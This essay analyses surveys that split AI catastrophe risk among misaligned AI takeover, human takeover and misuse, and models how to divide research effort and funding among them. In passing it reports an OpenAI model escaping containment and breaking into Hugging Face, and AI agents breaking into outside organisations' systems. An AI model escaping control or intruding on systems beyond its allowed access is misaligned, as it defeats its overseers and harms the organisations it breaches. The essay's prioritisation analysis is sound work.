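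The two categories of misuse are also hard to separate. The team defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use and put deliberate harm under "malicious use". But its example of "misuse" is a comment about a powerful tool in the wrong hands, which sounds deliberate. Karanam notes that few respondents said who would misuse AI or how. Adding the two categories would therefore overstate how many people worried about deliberate harm.

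A survey that asks people to divide the probability among scenarios can also report how many put each scenario first, but nobody can work out the shares from first choices alone. Outside researchers cannot count the first choices in the five-scenario survey because the individual answers are not public.

### The age of the answers

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the five-scenario survey, so the only such split by safety researchers is more than six years old. Later surveys of similar people asked different questions. The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* come closest to an update, but they ended in February 2024.

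The split could have moved in either direction since 2020. Turner said in an interview that language models can usually work out what someone wants from a few words. He saw this as evidence against older arguments for expecting takeover, which assumed that AI systems would keep misinterpreting requests. But someone who thinks the latest systems are good at hiding their aims might have become more worried about takeover.

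Survey answers can be many months old by the time they are published. AI Impacts published the results of its fourth edition 21 months after collecting the answers, and the Delphi report came out seven months after the panel finished. In late July 2026, Axios presented the panel's findings alongside the previous week's news that an OpenAI model had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. The experts had given their final answers eight months earlier, before the incident, but readers could easily have assumed they knew about it.

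Kauk's answers are the newest, but they may not reflect newer evidence. Half of the models came out by the first few days of March 2026, and none of them could search the web. The more recent models did not give clearly higher probabilities than the older ones.

The Summit survey and the ninth LEAP wave also took place before the July 2026 disclosures of AI agents breaking into outside organisations' systems, though the LEAP forecasters knew about some earlier warning signs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who expected governments to restrict AI releases in the near future cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability.

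The July disclosures would probably raise some estimates of the overall risk, but their effect on the split is harder to predict. One respondent might increase the share for misaligned AI, because a system that breaks out of containment is doing something its developer did not intend. Another might blame the company for not taking the time to secure its systems, and a third might think mainly of what criminals could do with a tool that capable.

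## From shares of risk to shares of effort

Respondents to the survey by Clarke and colleagues attributed about half of the risk of an AI catastrophe to misaligned AI. It does not follow that half of the effort against AI catastrophes should go to technical alignment research. Effort should be proportional to risk only under fairly strict conditions, and governance, as well as technical research, can reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

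### When effort should follow risk

Let r be a risk's share of the total, e the effort people put into reducing it, and t its tractability, meaning how much a given increase in effort achieves. Suppose that the benefit is:

benefit = r × t × ln(e)

The natural logarithm, ln, gives effort diminishing returns. Every doubling of effort brings the same benefit, so going from 100 researchers to 200 helps only as much as going from 10 to 20. The value of one more unit of effort is the slope of this curve, r × t / e.

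Now suppose a community has a fixed amount of effort to divide. If the next researcher would achieve more on misuse than on misaligned AI, moving someone from misaligned AI to misuse would help. At the best division no such move helps, so r × t / e must be the same for every risk. Effort is then proportional to r × t:

share of effort = (r × t) / (sum of r × t over all risks)

If every risk is equally tractable, t cancels out and effort should follow risk exactly. The mean shares in the survey were 49% for misaligned AI, 26% for war and misuse, and 25% for other scenarios, so misaligned AI should get 49% of the effort. If misaligned AI is only half as tractable as the rest, its share falls to about 32%:

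(49 × 0.5) / (49 × 0.5 + 26 + 25) = 24.5 / 75.5 ≈ 32%

War and misuse would then get 34% and other scenarios 33%. The largest risk would get the least effort, though only just.

The overall probability of an AI catastrophe does not affect the division of effort among the risks, because it multiplies every risk by the same number. Someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should divide effort the same way if they agree about shares and tractability, though they would disagree about how much to spend on AI risk overall.

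There is little evidence about tractability. The Delphi panel expected mitigation to remove a similar proportion of the catastrophic risk from misalignment as from weapons and cyberattacks. This is consistent with the risks being equally tractable, but the panellists may have imagined efforts of very different sizes.

### How quickly returns diminish

The logarithm is also an assumption. In a series of posts on how to prioritise research, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that expected benefits should often grow roughly with the logarithm of resources when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose a problem is as likely to need 10 to 20 researcher-years as 100 to 200 or 1,000 to 2,000. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of solving it.

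According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also tended to treat returns as logarithmic by default, but assumed that they diminish more slowly for the charity evaluator GiveWell. More generally, the value of the next unit of effort is r × t / e^η, where η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. The best amount of effort is proportional to (r × t)^(1/η).

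With η = 1, returns are logarithmic, and doubling the effort halves the value of the next unit. Open Philanthropy's figure for GiveWell was 0.375, so doubling the effort lowers that value by only about 23%. If the same figure applied to AI risk and every risk were equally tractable, misaligned AI should get 74% of the effort, war and misuse 14%, and other scenarios 12%. If returns diminished faster than logarithmically, with η = 2, misaligned AI should get only 41%. The same survey result could therefore justify giving misaligned AI anywhere from 41% to 74% of the effort, depending on η. No one has measured η for AI safety, and there is no particular reason to think the GiveWell figure applies to it.

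The logarithm is also only useful for intermediate levels of effort. As effort approaches zero, ln(e) falls without limit, so in the model, ignoring even a scenario with 0.1% of the risk is infinitely bad. With enough effort, the modelled benefit exceeds the whole risk.

### From scenarios to remedies

Even a perfect division of effort between scenarios would not tell a funder how much to spend on technical alignment research, because most kinds of work affect more than one scenario. Suppose alignment research would remove 20% of the risk from misaligned AI and have no other effect. Suppose a governance programme would remove 15% of that risk and also 15% of the risk from war and misuse. These percentages are invented, but with the survey's shares they give:

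alignment research: 0.20 × 49 = 9.8 points

governance: 0.15 × 49 + 0.15 × 26 = 7.35 + 3.9 = 11.25 points

A point here is one hundredth of the total AI risk. If the overall probability of a catastrophe is 10%, governance would lower it by about 1.1 percentage points and alignment research by about 1. Governance would reduce the risk from misaligned AI less than alignment research would, but it would reduce the total risk more.

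The order could easily change. Alignment research would save as much as the governance programme if it removed 23% of the risk from misaligned AI instead of 20%, and it would be better value if the governance programme cost over 15% more. The two savings also can't simply be added together. If each remedy removes the same proportion of whatever risk the other leaves, together they remove 32% of the risk from misaligned AI (1 − 0.80 × 0.85), and the total saving is about 19.6 points instead of 21.05.

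To calculate the value of a remedy properly, a funder needs an estimate of its effect on every scenario. None of the surveys asked for one. A remedy that helps with one scenario could make another worse. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses several such measures, and the table draws mostly on the guide's arguments.

| Measure | Misaligned AI takeover | AI-enabled human takeover | Misuse by terrorists or criminals |
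|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing AI systems for hidden goals | Less likely | Less likely | Little effect |
| Sharing the best AI systems widely | Unclear | Less likely | More likely, unless safeguards work |
| Having only one AI developer | Less likely | More likely | Less likely |
| More government oversight of AI companies | Probably less likely | Less likely by a company, more likely by a government | Probably less likely |

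Audits help against takeover by people and by AI systems because they make it harder for either to tamper with a system's goals. A single developer with no competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety, but it would also hold a dangerous amount of power. 80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to become that developer could raise the stakes of competition and encourage people to take bigger risks.

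### The people and money already in the field

The model assumes no existing work, but hundreds of people already work on AI risk. According to one count from September 2025, organisations focused on technical AI safety had 620 full-time staff, and organisations doing governance, advocacy, forecasting and other non-technical work had 489.

Both figures are rough. They miss many academics and other researchers whose employers do not call themselves AI safety organisations, and they include some people who work on other subjects. For example, one Cambridge centre is listed with 25 non-technical staff, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most powerful AI systems. The count also has no category for misuse. The technical figure covers research on both misaligned goals and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting an AI system to ignore its safeguards.

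Very few people specialise in AI-enabled human takeover. 80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen", and even fewer who work on it full-time. A LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration* names only three groups that do much of the work: Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, the author's organisation.

Funding figures are more recent. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders whose expected giving in 2026 totals about $1.85 billion. Their 2025 figures total about $570 million, although two funders have no figure for that year. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another. The bulletin does not divide the totals between technical research, governance and misuse.

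More than half of the expected money comes from Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives separate figures for biosecurity but not for governance, and it combines technical safety with security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations).

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, by what each recipient does. Only *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) directly compares technical and governance funding, using a dataset its author compiled from public records.

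| Source | Year | Technical safety or AI work | Governance | Closest figure for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million, including security and fieldbuilding | – | $65 million for all biosecurity |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion expected, including security and fieldbuilding | – | Over $150 million for all biosecurity, by September |
| *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* | 2025 | About $29 million for all AI work | Included in AI work | About $2.6 million for all biosecurity |
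| *A genealogy of AI safety* | 2023 | $24.6 million | $18.4 million | – |

Biosecurity is a poor measure of work against misuse because it includes protection against natural pandemics and leaves out cyberattacks. The ratio of more than five to one in Coefficient Giving's 2025 figures therefore does not show how the organization weighs misalignment against misuse.

In the 2023 figures, technical work received 57% of the money and governance 43%, but these figures are old and leave out most of the field's funding. In the same dataset, fieldbuilding received $326 million over the years, more than any other category. A fellowship might train one person who goes on to study hidden goals and another who drafts regulations, so nobody could assign its budget to technical work or governance when it was spent.

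It is therefore impossible to say whether current spending matches the survey's shares.

### Why a large risk may deserve less at the margin

In the model, the next person is worth r × t / e, which makes it possible to work out how large a neglected risk must be to deserve that person. Suppose 620 people work on misaligned AI and 36 on AI-enabled human takeover, and the two are equally tractable. The next person would do more good on human takeover if its share of the risk, r, satisfies:

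r / 36 > 49 / 620, so r > 2.8%

No survey has measured this share, but many people who worry about AI would probably put it above 3%.

The answer depends a lot on who counts as working on the problem. 80,000 Hours points out that governments, courts, universities and civil society already do a great deal to prevent more moderate concentrations of power. If this work is worth as much against an AI-enabled takeover as 1,000 specialists on top of the existing 36, the next person would do more good working on human takeover only if it made up more than about 82% of the risk, which is impossible if misaligned AI makes up 49%. Someone who thinks ordinary institutions would stop a would-be dictator can therefore reject the argument from neglect without disputing the number of specialists.

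The best use of the next dollar can also differ from the best division of the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a field has 1,000 units of effort, with 700 on misaligned AI and 150 each on war and misuse and on other scenarios. If the survey's shares are right and tractability is equal, misaligned AI should have 490 units. If nobody can move the existing effort, all new effort should go elsewhere until 700 is 49% of the total:

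700 / 0.49 ≈ 1,429

Misaligned AI should get none of the next 429 units, although it is the largest risk and should still end up with the most effort. After that, it should get 49% of every addition. The Summit respondents leaned against more work on misaligned AI, which is consistent with this kind of reasoning.

A field would usually take several years to grow by 43%, but Manifund's figures show that AI safety funding was expected to more than triple in one year. At that rate, a funder who was right to give nothing to work on misaligned AI in January could have needed to start funding it by the summer.

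The number of technical staff grew more slowly, by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate, growth of 43% would take almost two years. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Advice about where to give money can therefore go out of date faster than advice about where to work.

### What a vast research effort could save

Unlike a split by scenario, Bensinger's first question gives an estimate of the most that technical research could achieve. The median respondent gave a 20% probability to a drastic loss that two million researcher-years of work would have prevented. Taken at face value, this answer means that technical research could lower the probability of a drastic loss by at most about 20 percentage points. A respondent who answered 2% would put the limit at 2 points, and so has a good reason not to give technical research most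 of the available effort.

A high limit is not enough to justify hiring another researcher. Spread evenly, 20 points over two million researcher-years is 0.00001 points per researcher-year. But the early years of research may be worth far more than the later ones. Suppose people would do 10,000 researcher-years of safety research anyway before the first artificial general intelligence, and that returns are logarithmic from then on. The extra benefit per unit of ln(e) is:

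20 / ln(2,000,000 / 10,000) = 20 / 5.3 ≈ 3.8 points

The next researcher-year would be worth 3.8 / 10,000, or about 0.00038 points. That is 38 times the average.

Alternatively, alignment might need a single discovery that requires 500,000 researcher-years of preparation. The next researcher-year would then be worth almost nothing unless other people were going to do the rest. Respondents with either belief could have given the same answer of 20%.

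### Neglected scenarios and hedging

The splits are more useful as a warning against ignoring whole scenarios. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* warns against ignoring human takeover. It argues that even if researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their operators want, those operators could gain enormous power over everyone else. A field that worked only on alignment would be unprepared for this, and its success could make the danger worse. Clarke and colleagues likewise concluded from their survey that researchers should explore more scenarios.

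The logarithmic model can show how much neglect matters. It has the convenient property that any bad division of effort does as much damage as cutting the whole budget by some percentage and dividing the rest perfectly. If w is the ideal share for each risk and s is the actual share, the fraction of the budget left after the equivalent cut is:

exp(−sum of w × ln(w / s))

Suppose the ideal split of effort is 49% on misaligned AI and 26% and 25% on the other two groups of scenarios. Dividing effort equally among the three would be as bad as keeping the ideal split but losing about 5% of the budget. Putting 90% into misaligned AI and 5% into each of the others would be as bad as losing 41%.

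This is a fairly good answer to the objection that the survey numbers are too unstable to use, because they don't have to be precise. If misaligned AI is half as tractable as the other risks, and the field follows the survey's shares anyway, the mistake is also equivalent to losing only about 5% of the budget. A tenfold difference in tractability would raise the loss to about 32%. The logarithm also overstates the harm of near-total neglect, because it treats zero effort as infinitely bad.

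The splits can also serve as a hedge when people disagree. Suppose only one scenario is a real danger, nobody knows which, and effort on the others will be wasted. If p is the probability that a scenario is the real danger, the expected benefit is the sum of p × ln(e) over all scenarios, up to a constant. This has the same form as before, so the best share of effort for each scenario is its probability. Two camps that cannot persuade each other could reasonably divide a budget according to how likely an impartial observer thinks each is to be right.

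Coefficient Giving says that its thematic AI teams already hedge across different arrival dates for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. A separate team plans for its arrival within the next few years. Other funders specialise. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Jaan Tallinn, the original donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives priority to efforts to restrict AI. Not every organisation needs to hedge, because several specialised funders could together produce a balanced field. But when one funder provides over half the money, its choices largely determine the balance.

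### Reasons to depart from the split

The unstable numbers are still a problem for large decisions, and they were one of Clarke's reasons for advising against using the five-scenario survey to set research priorities. Respondents also put a quarter of the risk under "other", and it is hard to fund work to prevent unspecified scenarios. A funder could pay people to work out what those scenarios are, but probably would not want to spend a quarter of its budget on that.

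Individuals have another reason not to follow the split, because they cannot divide themselves between four fields and may be much better at one of them. In the model, once the community has divided its effort well, one more person adds the same value whichever risk they work on, so each newcomer should choose the work they would do best.

When effort is badly divided, fit has to compete with neglect. Take the earlier figures of 620 people working on misaligned AI and 36 on human takeover, and suppose human takeover accounts for 10% of the risk. An equally able person would do about 3.5 times as much good on human takeover:

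(10 / 36) / (49 / 620) ≈ 3.5

Someone who is four times as productive in alignment research should therefore stay there. 80,000 Hours thinks more people should work on extreme power concentration, but that for now most people should keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

The link between risk and effort is even weaker for work that helps in many scenarios. A funder who believes that audits help against both kinds of takeover has less need to know which kind is more likely. The shares of risk still matter when two such projects compete for funding, since the funder should usually choose the one that helps mainly against larger risks.

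Some risks may also attract enough effort from other people. The model can account for this by counting everyone's work in e, including that of governments and companies, but this requires predicting what others will do. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but was expected to give $250 million in 2026. Its priorities include resilience against biological and cyber threats. Someone who chose to work on misuse in 2025 because it was neglected could soon find many more people working on it.

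Such predictions can also be too optimistic. The Foundation said in June that it was finalising grants, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November 2026. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund reports that this does not seem to have materialised. If another funder had relied on the Navigation Fund to support some of the work, that work would not have been done.

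Finally, some work could make a risk worse. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity about AI-enabled power grabs could give ideas to people who want power, or prompt others to seize it first because they expect their rivals to try. Tractability would then be negative, so the best amount of that work would be none, however large the risk. 80,000 Hours responds that careful people can make such backfires less likely, and that the problem is important and neglected enough to work on despite the danger.
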